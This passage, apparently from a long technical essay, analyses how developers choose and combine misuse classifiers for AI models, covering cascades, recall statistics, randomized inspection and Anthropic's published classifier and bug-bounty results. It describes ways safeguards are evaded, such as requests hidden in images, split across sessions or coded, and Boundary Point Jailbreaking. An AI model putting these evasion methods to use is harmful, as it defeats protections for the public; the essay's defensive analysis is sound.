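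Recall is an estimate from a limited number of attacks, often written by a red team, whose job is to attack the system before criminals do. Suppose the team draws *n* attacks at random from a class and the placement catches all of them. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So the team can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below roughly 3/*n*:

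| Attacks tested, with no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

False positive rates have the same kind of sampling error, but a provider can test on far more benign traffic than attacks. BELLS-O, for example, has only 100 harmful prompts in each category, so a classifier that catches all 100 could still miss 3% of attacks in that category.

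The limit also applies to only one class at a time. With 20 classes, some of the limits may well be wrong. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, the developer has to use about 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, which is 6% with 100 attacks per class.

Reusing the same requests weakens the result further. Waibl and colleagues created 6,406 jailbreak prompts by disguising each of 720 requests in several ways. These variants are useful for comparing disguises, but if a classifier's success depends mainly on the underlying request, 300 variants of 30 requests may provide little more evidence than 30 independent attacks.

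Optimisation can also make the chosen placement's measured recall too high. If many placements have a true recall of 88% in some class, a few of them will reach 90% on 200 test attacks by luck, and a solver that minimises the burden on benign users may pick one of those. The developer can correct for this by holding out some attacks and using them only to check the final choice.

### How broad classes hide gaps

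Average recall over a broad class can hide a type of attack that a classifier never catches. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested safety classifiers on harmful requests in different formats, including pictures of text. Text-only classifiers blocked none of the requests in pictures. Suppose a developer puts all disguised requests in one class, and a tenth of the test attacks are pictures. A text classifier that catches everything else then has 90% recall and meets the target, but an attacker who uses pictures always gets through.

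Separating the two types shows the gap and lets the developer look for a way to close it that blocks few additional benign requests. When Zhang and colleagues first had another model transcribe the pictures, Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the attacks and 9 points more of a set of benign requests that resemble harmful ones. With the same step, WildGuard blocked 84 points more of the attacks and 69 points more of the benign requests. Each classifier combined with transcription is therefore a separate option, with its own recall and its own rate of blocking benign requests.

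Random testing may not reveal that a classifier misses a rare type of attack. A type that makes up 1% of a class has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 randomly chosen test attacks. Developers can deliberately test rare types more often, but dividing a class into types requires more test data. If a class with 300 test attacks is split into ten equal types, each type has only 30 attacks, and catching all 30 shows only that the miss rate for that type is probably below 10%.

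## What if classifiers detect more together than apart?

Recall has diminishing returns only if the service acts whenever any classifier flags an exchange. In a cascade, by contrast, a classifier that needs little compute (the screen) reads all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one (the confirmer), and only the confirmer can block anything.

A screen flags suspicious traffic and sends it to a confirmer, which decides what to block. Either one alone blocks nothing, because the screen relies on the confirmer to block and the confirmer only receives traffic from the screen. Together they may block 90% of attacks. The confirmer therefore adds nothing when deployed alone but 90 percentage points when the screen is already deployed, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

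The greedy rule never finds this pair, because neither stage covers any class by itself.

### What a confirmer does to the cost

Suppose the screen flags 95% of attacks and 550 of every 10,000 benign exchanges. The confirmer keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Deployed | Attacks blocked | Benign exchanges refused per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen that only escalates | 0% | 0 |
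| Confirmer that reads only escalated traffic | 0% | 0 |
| Both | 90% | 5.5 |
| Screen that blocks whatever it flags | 95% | 550 |

Adding the confirmer to the screen in the last row reduces refusals by 99% and recall by 5 points. The covering model can't represent this because it assumes that adding a classifier never lowers the cost or the coverage.

If the screen only escalates, each stage alone refuses nobody, so either stage adds more cost to benign users when the other is already deployed. *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* (2026) shows that when a budget limits a cost that grows this way, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a good approximation in general. Its guarantees for greedy selection require a limit on how fast the added costs grow, and here the confirmer adds no cost alone but 5.5 once the screen is deployed.

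The zeros in the table come from how the classifiers are connected, not from any weakness in the confirmer. If the confirmer read all traffic at the same threshold, it would block at least as many attacks as it does when it reads only what the screen passes on. Developers use cascades mainly because running an accurate classifier on everything takes too much computation.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade can also be slightly more accurate than its confirmer alone. Suppose a confirmer that reads everything catches 90% of attacks and refuses 10 benign exchanges in 10,000. A lenient screen might send the confirmer 99% of those attacks but only half of those benign exchanges. The cascade then catches 89% of attacks and refuses 5 benign exchanges. The developer can lower the confirmer's threshold until refusals return to 10, which may raise recall above 90%. This works only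 if the two classifiers make different mistakes on benign traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that the gain may disappear if attackers find it easier to fool the screen.

### The submodularity ratio

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced a number that describes how far a measure is from having diminishing returns. Let *f(A)* be the protection that placement *A* provides. Take a placement *L* and a group *S* of other classifiers, and compare two quantities:

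- the sum of the gains from adding each member of *S* to *L* on its own
- the gain from adding all of *S* to *L* at once

The submodularity ratio *γ* is the smallest value of the first quantity divided by the second, over all the placements and groups considered. If *f* is submodular, *γ* is at least 1.

Das and Kempe studied the choice of *k* variables for a linear regression and proved that the greedy rule achieves at least 1 − *e*^(−*γ*) of the best result. The proof slightly modifies the one for the 63% guarantee. Adding the best *k* items would close the remaining gap, so their separate gains add up to at least *γ* times the gap. At least one of them therefore closes at least *γ*/*k* of it. The greedy rule picks the item with the largest gain, so after *k* steps at most (1 − *γ*/*k*)^*k* of the original gap remains.

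Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram (2024), in *Submodular Information Selection for Hypothesis Testing with Misclassification Penalties*, give a corresponding bound for full coverage at the lowest cost. The logarithm in the bound is divided by *γ*. The last column below assumes 20 attack classes, with one still uncovered before the last choice:

| *γ* | Guaranteed share of the best coverage, equal costs | Limit on cost, as a multiple of the minimum |
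|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 7.0 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 13 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 31 |
| 0 | 0% | None |

In the cascade, the two classifiers add 0 points each separately and 90 points together, so *γ* is 0. Supermodular curvature, the measure in *Greed is Still Good* (2018), also gives no guarantee here. It compares what an item adds alone with what it adds when everything else is present, and the confirmer adds 0 points alone and 90 with everything else present.

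The ratio *γ* is a worst case over all groups, so one cascade on a list of 30 candidates makes it zero. The practical loss can be much smaller. With equal costs, the greedy rule still covers at least 63% of what the best placement without a cascade would cover. Bhargav and colleagues also found that greedy selection was close to optimal in 200 random simulations that didn't meet the conditions for their guarantee. But if only a cascade can catch some attack class, the greedy rule will always miss it.

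Intermediate ratios arise when classifiers' outputs are combined. Suppose a misuse score responds equally to harmful intent and to technical vocabulary, which vary independently. On its own, the score explains half of the variation in intent. A detector of technical vocabulary explains none of it, but subtracting its output from the misuse score leaves only intent, so together they explain all of the variation. The separate gains add up to 50% and the joint gain is 100%, so *γ* is 0.5.

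Das and Kempe also prove a lower limit on the ratio for linear regression. For two scores, the limit is 1 minus their correlation. The correlation in this example is 0.71, so the limit is 0.29. In their experiments on real data, too, the ratio was well above the limit that correlations alone would give.

### Adding partners together

A developer who builds a cascade knows which classifiers depend on each other and can give the algorithm this information. In *Constrained Monotone Function Maximization and the Supermodular Degree*, Feldman and Izsak (2014) count, for each item, the other items that can increase its contribution. If every item has at most *d* of these partners, a modified greedy rule that considers each item along with its partners achieves at least 1 − *e*^(−1/(*d* + 1)) of the best result. This is 39% if items have at most one partner and 28% if they have at most two. The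 running time grows exponentially with *d*.

Counting partners can exaggerate the problem. Suppose any one of ten screens can feed the same confirmer, and all ten escalate the same attacks. The confirmer needs only one of them, but counting all ten as partners lowers the guarantee to 8.7%. In *Capturing Complementarity in Set Functions by Going Beyond Submodularity/Subadditivity*, Chen, Teng and Zhang (2018) instead measure the size of the largest group that helps an item more than any smaller part of the group does. Here that group has one member, so the guarantee returns to 39%.

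These methods can't find combinations that nobody suspects. Feldman and Izsak describe a case in which one particular half of the candidates works, but every other set of that size or smaller achieves nothing, so failed tests don't help find it. With 20 classifiers, there are 184,756 halves to test.

### Anthropic's separate classifiers

Anthropic's published systems use both kinds of cooperation, pooled evidence and cascades. The earliest, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), has an input classifier for prompts and an output classifier for answers, and either can block an exchange. Anthropic trained both on examples that other models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The input classifier also learned to block prompts that try to set up a code for the answer that the output classifier couldn't read.

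A prototype withstood more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers against chemical weapons requests and expanded the list of permitted topics. With these classifiers, the model refused over 95% of a set of new jailbreaks, compared with 14% without them. The computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%, and refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. That increase is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true figure could easily be between 0.2 and 0.55 points.

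Sharma and colleagues also tested the parts of the prototype on a sample of the testers' prompts. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only its own safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that still succeeded after the input classifier was added, but this lowered the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points. To test for diminishing returns, we would also need to know how much the output classifier lowers the success rate without the input classifier.

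For the later system, Anthropic set the two thresholds together, searching for the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping the whole system's false positives under fixed limits. This search requires no assumption about how the classifiers' detections or false positives add up.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

In later testing, attackers could get past the pair of separate classifiers by scattering a request through harmless material, as well as by using the coded answers described earlier. Such disguises usually make the answers worse. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, one of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%.

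Two classifiers that each see half of an exchange can both miss an attack that is obvious from the whole. As the opening section described, Anthropic replaced such a pair with an exchange classifier that reads both halves, and the new classifier had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt. A vulnerability counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

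If both systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still do this well about one time in four by chance. The time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four attacks on the separate pair got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

The improvement had a price, since the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair.

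### Two cascades

Anthropic next put a smaller exchange classifier (the screen) in front of a larger one (the confirmer). The screen used about a third as much computation as the confirmer and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If the confirmer uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units, most of it for the screen.

The final version replaced the screen with a probe that uses negligible compute. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so total compute fell to about 0.055 units, one-eighth as much as before. This version added 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the confirmer's and blocked the exchange if the sum was too high, rather than letting the confirmer decide alone.

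| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computation, relative to the separate pair | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the final cascade refused about one in 110 of those exchanges, or 0.05% of traffic. A service that blocked everything the probe escalated would have refused the full 5.5%, but a developer using the probe alone would choose a much stricter threshold. When the probe and the confirmer were set to refuse the same share of a public set of conversations, the probe did almost as well against a fixed set of attacks, although it flagged more benign scientific requests.

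Averaging the probe's score with the confirmer's worked better than using either alone. They probably combined well because the probe's scores were less correlated with the confirmer's than another separate classifier's were. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the best weights using the same attacks as in the comparison, so the measured gain may be slightly too large, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

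The new design achieved less than the fall in refusals from 0.38 points to 0.05% suggests. Anthropic's newer version of the separate pair refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The final cascade also refused more traffic than either of the two systems before it. Its clearest advantage is how little computation it uses.

The robustness figures aren't fully comparable either. The separate pair protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems protected Claude Opus 4, and the last protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues think the protected model matters little when comparing the pair with the exchange classifier, because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Before testing the cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the largest reward to $35,000 and gave testers practice questions, which may have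 made each attempt more effective.

If we ignore these differences and pool the three newer systems, they had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If all the systems were equally vulnerable, a gap this large in the newer ones' favour would appear only about one time in 22. This is reasonable evidence that reading both sides of an exchange helps, but it doesn't show which of the three newer systems is safest. Paid testers found no attack on either cascade that answered all eight questions in enough detail, but experts outside the reward programme found such attacks on the first cascade, using considerable effort and automated tools.

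### A whole pipeline as one candidate

The covering model works again if the developer lists each complete pipeline as a single candidate, with one set of attack classes that it catches and one set of benign users whom it refuses. If the service blocks a request whenever any pipeline flags it, adding a pipeline never removes coverage, and coverage has diminishing returns.

Suppose the developer in the four-classifier example can also build a cascade that catches classes c and f and refuses 2 in 10,000 benign users. If the cascade's screen and confirmer are listed as separate candidates, the greedy rule selects neither and ends with R and S, for a total of 15 refusals per 10,000 benign users. If the cascade is listed as one candidate, the rule selects it first because it adds only 2/2 = 1 refusal per class. The rule then selects R, which covers the other four classes and adds 6 refusals. The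 total is 8, the lowest possible, compared with a minimum of 10 without the cascade.

The list can grow quickly, however. With 20 classifiers that can each serve at any stage, the number of possible pipelines is:

| Maximum number of stages | One threshold per classifier | Five thresholds per classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 9,600 |
| 3 | 7,240 | 864,600 |

With no limit on length, there are about 6.6 × 10^18 possible pipelines, even with only one threshold per classifier. If a pipeline blocks an input only when every stage flags it, the order of the stages affects computation and delay but not what gets blocked. Ignoring order leaves 1,048,575 combinations, and that number roughly doubles with each extra classifier.

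As with combined recall, the developer can calculate what any cascade would have blocked, including one that averages scores, from all 20 classifiers' recorded scores without testing every pipeline. The developer can't calculate an exchange classifier's results from the scores of separate input and output classifiers, because it uses information that neither of them had. They have to train and test it, then add it to the list as an ordinary candidate.

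### Pipelines that share parts

Even in a short list of pipelines, the harms to benign users may overlap. Suppose two cascades use the same screen, which delays 550 of every 10,000 benign exchanges while a confirmer checks them. If a delay does one-hundredth as much harm as a refusal, these delays do as much harm as 5.5 refusals. Each confirmer also refuses 5 benign exchanges, and the two confirmers refuse different ones. Each cascade on its own then does as much harm as 10.5 refusals, but if the confirmers run at the same time, both cascades together do as much harm as 15.5 refusals, not 21. A developer who adds the separate totals may reject the second cascade even though it would add only 5 refusals.

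This resembles the double counting of benign users whom several classifiers flag, but here the developer knows exactly which part is shared. They can give each part and each pipeline its own variable in the integer program. A pipeline's variable can be 1 only if the variables for all its parts are 1. The program then counts a shared screen once and each pipeline's refusals separately.

If every pipeline has two parts and only the parts have costs, this is set cover by pairs. Johnson, Breslau and colleagues (2016) describe the problem in *Near-Optimal Disjoint-Path Facility Location Through Set Cover by Pairs*. They encountered it when placing equipment to monitor an internet provider's network, where two monitors together could measure losses at a point that had no equipment of its own. They prove that it is much harder to approximate than ordinary set cover. Under an assumption slightly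 stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor of 2^((log *n*)^(1 − *ε*)) for *n* elements and any *ε* above zero. This factor is far larger than ln *n* when *n* is large.

Choosing the best pair at each step gives only a weak guarantee. *On the Approximability and Hardness of the Minimum Connected Dominating Set* (2017) shows that if the smallest solution has *K* parts, this rule uses at most on the order of *K*² ln *n* parts. Here the parts are classifiers and *n* is the number of attack classes. The bound grows with *K*² because *K* classifiers form *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, and the best solution's coverage may be spread evenly over them. If the smallest solution has 5 classifiers and there are 20 attack classes, the bound is about 30 rounds, or 60 classifiers, which is no help to a developer who has only 20.

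Solvers can often still find an exact solution. Johnson and colleagues used a standard solver on an integer program of this kind, and it found the optimum for all but two of their test networks with up to 150 possible sites. A developer with a few dozen screens and confirmers therefore has a good chance of finding the best combination, provided they limit the length of the pipelines.

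## What happens when attackers adapt and new attack classes appear?

The covering program has conditions only for known attack classes, so a full cover may catch all of a new class or none of it. Suppose attackers in the four-classifier example discover class g, a harmful request hidden in a picture. If P and Q read only text, the placement that covers all six known classes catches no attacks in class g.

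Minimising cost can make this worse, because an optimal cover leaves out every classifier that adds nothing against known attack classes. S is unnecessary when P and Q are deployed, but it reads account histories and might have flagged an account that suddenly sent hundreds of pictures. Requiring a backup classifier for every known class keeps some variety in what the classifiers examine, but raises the cost from 10 to 25.

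Probes can perform much worse on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 collections of prompts. With the usual method, which tests on new prompts from the same collections, a probe had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole collection at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912, so the probe ranked a benign prompt above an attack about 22 times as often. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points, partly because probes learn what each collection looks like. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time.

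A classifier can also miss one new class of attack entirely while still catching others. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tests a classifier on three kinds of attack that differ from its training data. At the default threshold, the classifier caught all 160 attacks of two kinds but none of the 60 attacks of the third, which disguises a request in a structured format. At a much lower threshold, it caught all three kinds and flagged none of 2,000 benign prompts. But a developer would learn that the default threshold was too high only after seeing the third kind of attack. The benign sample is also small enough that the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.15%, three times the rate of Anthropic's latest published system.

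A developer can copy Fomin's method by training the classifiers without one known attack class, measuring recall on that class, and repeating this for every class. If the classifiers catch 14 of 20 held-out classes, 70% is a reasonable guess for the chance that they will catch a new class that resembles the old ones. That guess may be too high, because attackers have good reason to look for classes that differ from the old ones.

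### When the attacker picks the class

With a budget of 6 to 9 benign users per 10,000, the best placement in the original example is R, which covers four of the six classes. If attackers choose classes at random, R catches 67% of attacks. Attackers who know that R misses c and f can split every request over several messages or sessions, and R then catches none of them.

Weights based on past traffic have the same problem. If 90% of last month's attacks were direct requests, class a gets most of the weight. Blocking direct requests then makes attackers switch to other classes, so last month's shares no longer apply.

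R still has some value against such attackers, because splitting a request takes more work than asking directly. Some will give up, and others will get worse answers. The covering model can't represent that extra work, because it treats an uncovered class as equally open whether an attack takes a minute or a month.

### Random inspection

A defender that can't watch everything at once can vary what it watches. Dahan, Sela and Amin (2017) study this as a game in *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*. A utility company places a limited number of detectors in a pipeline network, and an attacker chooses which pipes to damage. Each side may choose at random, and neither sees the other's choice in advance.

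The smallest set cover, of size *n\**, is the smallest set of detectors that can watch every pipe. The largest set packing, of size *m\**, is the largest group of pipes in which no two can be watched from the same detector position. If the company has *k* detectors, fewer than *n\**, and the attacker makes fewer than *m\** attacks at once, the expected share of attacks detected when both play optimally is between *k*/*n\** and *k*/*m\**.

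The company achieves the lower limit by rotating its detectors through the positions of a smallest cover, watching each position *k*/*n\** of the time. The attacker achieves the upper limit by spreading attacks over a largest packing, where each detector can catch at most one attack.

In the four-classifier example, P and Q are a smallest cover, so *n\** is 2. No classifier catches both a and f, and no group of three classes has this property, so *m\** is also 2. A developer who runs one classifier at a time can therefore guarantee catching 50% of attacks, by tossing a coin between P and Q:

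| Deployed | Benign users flagged per 10,000, on average | Caught if the attacker picks a class at random | Caught if the attacker picks the best class |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 6 | 67% | 0% |
| P or Q, by coin toss | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| P and Q | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The coin toss guarantees more than R and flags fewer people on any one day. Over many days it flags all ten people whom P and Q flag, but each only half as often as if both classifiers ran every day.

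Dahan and colleagues prove that when the defender plays optimally, every component has some chance of being inspected. So a defender who faces this kind of attacker should never leave a class permanently uncovered. The ordinary budget program does so whenever the budget is too small to cover every class. The optimal detection rate doesn't depend on how many attacks the attacker can make, if that number is below *m\**.

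Rotation works well on real networks. In a network of 34 pipes, *n\** is 4 and *m\** is 3, and guaranteeing 75% detection takes at least three detectors. *n\** and *m\** were equal in 6 of 13 water networks, and rotation is optimal in those six. Across all 13, its detection rate was on average at most 2.7% below the optimal rate.

Rotating through a smallest cover isn't always best. In the earlier example, three classifiers catch a and b, b and c, and a and c. Any two of them cover all three classes, but rotating between those two catches the attacker's best class only half the time. Choosing among all three at random catches each class two-thirds of the time.

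### Cheap retries

Damaging a pipe is risky, but sending another prompt usually involves very little effort or risk. If the service tosses a new coin for every request, an attacker who sends five requests has about a 97% chance of getting at least one through. Fixing the result for each account is no better, because an attacker who gets blocked on class a knows that P is running and can switch to class d.

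Attackers already learn from refusals. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. The method adds random distortions to harmful prompts until some get through, and uses the share that get through as a score. It then removes the distortions while improving the attack text to keep the score high. Choosing a classifier at random would make that score less precise, but the attacker could average over more attempts.

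Randomising is more useful when detection ends the attack. Suppose someone needs ten harmful answers, each exchange has an independent 50% chance of inspection, and a single detection permanently closes the account. The chance of getting all ten is about 0.1%. Random inspection suits staff who review stored conversations and can read only a small sample. It works only if attackers can't easily open new accounts and the first few answers aren't enough to do the damage.

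*Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion* (Tang, 2018) includes this time limit in a game about computer viruses. The defender wins if the virus fails to reach a certain number of machines, or if a monitor detects it before it reaches a smaller number. The attacker knows the probability that the defender will choose each set of monitors, but not which set the defender actually chose.

Tang's algorithm starts with one placement and one attack. At each step, it finds the best randomized strategy for each side using the placements and attacks listed so far. It then adds the attack that does best against the defender's strategy and a placement that does well against the attacker's. An AI developer could replace the attack search with a red team, so that the list of attack classes grows in response to the classifiers.

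### A new class in June 2026

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows what can happen when there is a new attack for classifiers to cover. Amazon researchers got around the model's safeguards by prompting it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The export controls that followed on June 12 barred only foreign nationals from using the model, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone.

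The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained the classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says what still gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

In the original example, suppose a new classifier T catches class g and flags 3 more benign users in 10,000. Covering every class then means flagging at least 13 benign users in 10,000 instead of 10, even if g matters little.

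According to Anthropic, the real technique mattered very little. Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and in Anthropic's tests even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit demonstration. If the technique gives attackers nothing new, it has a weight of zero in the budget program and is left uncovered. Covering it was probably still worthwhile for Anthropic, because the alternative was to keep the model offline.

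One weakness of the argument is that Anthropic compared the models only on what the Amazon researchers had obtained, and someone else might have used the same technique to obtain more. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it thinks the technique reached only into the safety margin. At the time, the US administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Government researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extremely strong.

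### Weights from a severity scale

To settle such disputes, Anthropic and its partners drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Four scores determine the level:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
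- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the resulting score is a minimum. Reviewers may raise it, for example because no fix is available soon, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times as serious as the one below, so a developer could use the levels to weight classes. If "several" means four, levels 1 to 4 have weights of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and covering one CJS-4 class is worth as much as covering 64 CJS-1 classes. The choice of factor matters a lot, since a factor of three would reduce the CJS-4 weight from 64 to 27.

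The weights also change over time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak is CJS-0. A developer can then remove a classifier that was needed only for that class. Publishing a technique raises its weight, because a technique that anyone can look up scores higher on discoverability.

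Two of CNAS's four proposed criteria, how widely a jailbreak works and how dangerous the content is, resemble Anthropic's first two. CNAS also considers whether the jailbreak works only for a single message or throughout an agent's long task, which Anthropic's scale doesn't score separately. CNAS wants government agencies to reproduce and assess each jailbreak, which would avoid relying on a developer to grade failures of its own product.

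Adding up weights still assumes that attackers don't respond. If they do, the developer should minimise the most damage that any one class can cause. Suppose a review team can check for only one of two attack classes at a time, with weights of 16 and 4. If the team checks for the more serious class 80% of the time, the expected damage is 3.2 whichever class the attacker picks. If it always checked for that class, attackers could switch to the other and cause damage of 4.

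### Requirements that arrive one at a time

In online set cover, attack classes appear one by one, and the developer must cover each new class immediately without removing any earlier classifier. In the earlier list, one broad classifier flags 61 users and six narrow ones flag 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60. A natural way to respond to jailbreak reports is to add, for each new class, whichever classifier catches it and flags the fewest users. The developer then ends up with all six narrow classifiers, which flag 147 users, more than twice as many as necessary.

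The competitive ratio is the largest factor by which the final cost can exceed the cost of the best placement chosen in hindsight. With *m* candidates and *n* classes, the best algorithms achieve a ratio of order log *m* × log *n*. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The problem is hard partly because an adversary chooses the order in which classes arrive. Gupta, Kehne and Levin (2021), in *Random Order Set Cover is as Easy as Offline*, show that if the order is random, the ratio falls to order log(*mn*). With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 classes, the ratio is about 16 instead of 64, ignoring constants.

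Their simplest algorithm assumes equal costs and a known number *k* of classifiers in the best cover. It starts by listing every group of *k* classifiers. When an uncovered class arrives, it picks a random group from the list and deploys a random member of it, along with any one classifier that catches the new class. It then deletes every group that misses the class. If most groups on the list cover many of the remaining classes, the random member probably covers a good share of them. If not, the new class probably eliminates many groups, which narrows the search for the best cover.

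Real attack classes probably arrive in an order between these extremes. Attackers look for whatever the current classifiers miss, but they rarely know enough about the candidate list to construct the worst possible order.

The ratio for adversarial order extends to other measures of protection. Gupta and Levin prove a similar ratio, also a product of two logarithms, for online submodular cover, as long as any deployment that meets today's requirements also meets yesterday's. Adding an attack class or raising a recall target satisfies this condition, but dropping a class doesn't. The problem becomes intractable without the condition.

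The ban on removing classifiers would make sense if they were like equipment that is bought once. But misuse classifiers burden the people they flag each day, and a developer can end that burden by switching a classifier off.

### How much of a placement has to change

If the developer can remove classifiers, it can find the best placement again whenever a class appears or disappears. The new placement may share no classifiers with the old one. Suppose the six classes on the list above arrive in order of how many users their narrow classifiers flag. After four classes, the narrow classifiers flag 57 users, while the broad one would flag 61. The fifth class would raise the narrow classifiers' total to 87, so the best response is to remove all four and deploy the broad classifier.

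Theorists use "recourse" to mean the number of additions and removals. Here it is five, compared with one for adding the fifth narrow classifier. Every change requires retesting the combined system, and users must get used to different refusals.

The ordinary greedy rule can replace its whole selection after one small change in requirements. Gupta and Levin (2020), in *Fully-Dynamic Submodular Cover with Bounded Recourse*, avoid this by keeping an ordered list of all candidates and deploying each one that adds coverage to those before it. When requirements change, their algorithm adjusts the list locally until it again resembles one that an approximate greedy rule would produce. For set cover, a version of the algorithm makes only a constant number of changes to the selection per requirement added or removed, averaged over time, and keeps the cost within a factor of order log *n* of the minimum.

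A limit on the average number of changes still allows an occasional day on which almost everything changes. Solomon and Uzrad (2025), in *Dynamic Set Cover with Worst-Case Recourse*, give an algorithm that makes at most a constant number of changes at every step. When the sets have similar costs, the cover it maintains costs at most slightly more than 2 ln *n* times the minimum. Bhattacharya, Cen and Panigrahi (2025), in *Fully Dynamic Set Cover*, allow up to order log *n* changes per step and also limit the computing time for each update.

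With 200 classes, 2 ln *n* is about 10.6, which is too weak to be much use on a short list. A developer can instead modify the integer program to penalize each change in which classifiers are deployed. The penalty applies if *xⱼ* becomes 0 for a classifier already in use, or 1 for any other classifier. Both penalties are linear, so an ordinary solver can handle them. At the fifth class in the example, switching to the broad classifier flags 26 fewer users but requires four more changes. The switch is worthwhile if the developer considers one change less harmful than flagging 6.5 more users.

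### Adding a classifier or retraining one

These algorithms assume that each candidate classifier always catches the same attack classes and flags the same people. This assumption holds when a developer responds to a new attack class by adding a classifier. If the service blocks whatever any classifier flags, every class that was already covered stays covered, and the number of benign users flagged stays the same or rises.

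Retraining a classifier changes the set of attacks it catches and the set of benign users it flags. A retrained P might catch g as well as a, b and c, and flag 4 users instead of 5. It might also stop catching b. The August retraining of Fable 5's biology classifier greatly reduced false flags, which adding another blocking classifier could not have done. Anthropic calls its June classifier both "new" and "improved", so it may have replaced an existing one.

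After retraining a classifier, the developer has to measure its whole row in the table again. With 300 test attacks for each of 20 classes, that means running 6,000 attacks, plus enough benign traffic to measure the false positive rate. Adding a classifier requires similar tests for its row, but the other rows stay valid. The hypothetical service in Clymer and colleagues' safety case retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so its table would be out of date every day.

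Retraining on one new attack also doesn't prepare a classifier for the next. Fomin tried several standard ways to make probes less dependent on particular collections, including adversarial training and reweighting training examples, but none closed the performance gap on unfamiliar collections.

### Measuring effort instead of coverage

A developer can also measure how much work it takes to get past the safeguards by any route. Clymer and colleagues base their example safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) on this measure. Experts write a set of requests that together represent a path to large-scale harm. A paid red team tries to get them answered, and the developer records how long each tester takes to get each number of answers. A separate test estimates how much time account bans would add.

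The developer then estimates how many attackers the extra time would deter. If a novice makes *Q* useful requests per day with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E(r)* days, then progress that would have taken *r*/*Q* days now takes *r*/*Q* + *E(r)*. For example, an attacker who needs 200 answers at 10 a day, and 60 days to evade the safeguards, would take 80 days instead of 20. If 40% of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 80, the safeguards stop seven-eighths of those who would otherwise have got all 200 answers.

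Ranking placements by the effort needed to beat them can give a different order from ranking them by the number of attack classes they cover. A placement that covers all six known classes might be beaten by a new trick in six hours, while one that leaves class f open might take 100 hours of coordinating accounts to beat. The red team isn't limited to the developer's list of disguises, so its results include some attacks that a coverage table would miss.

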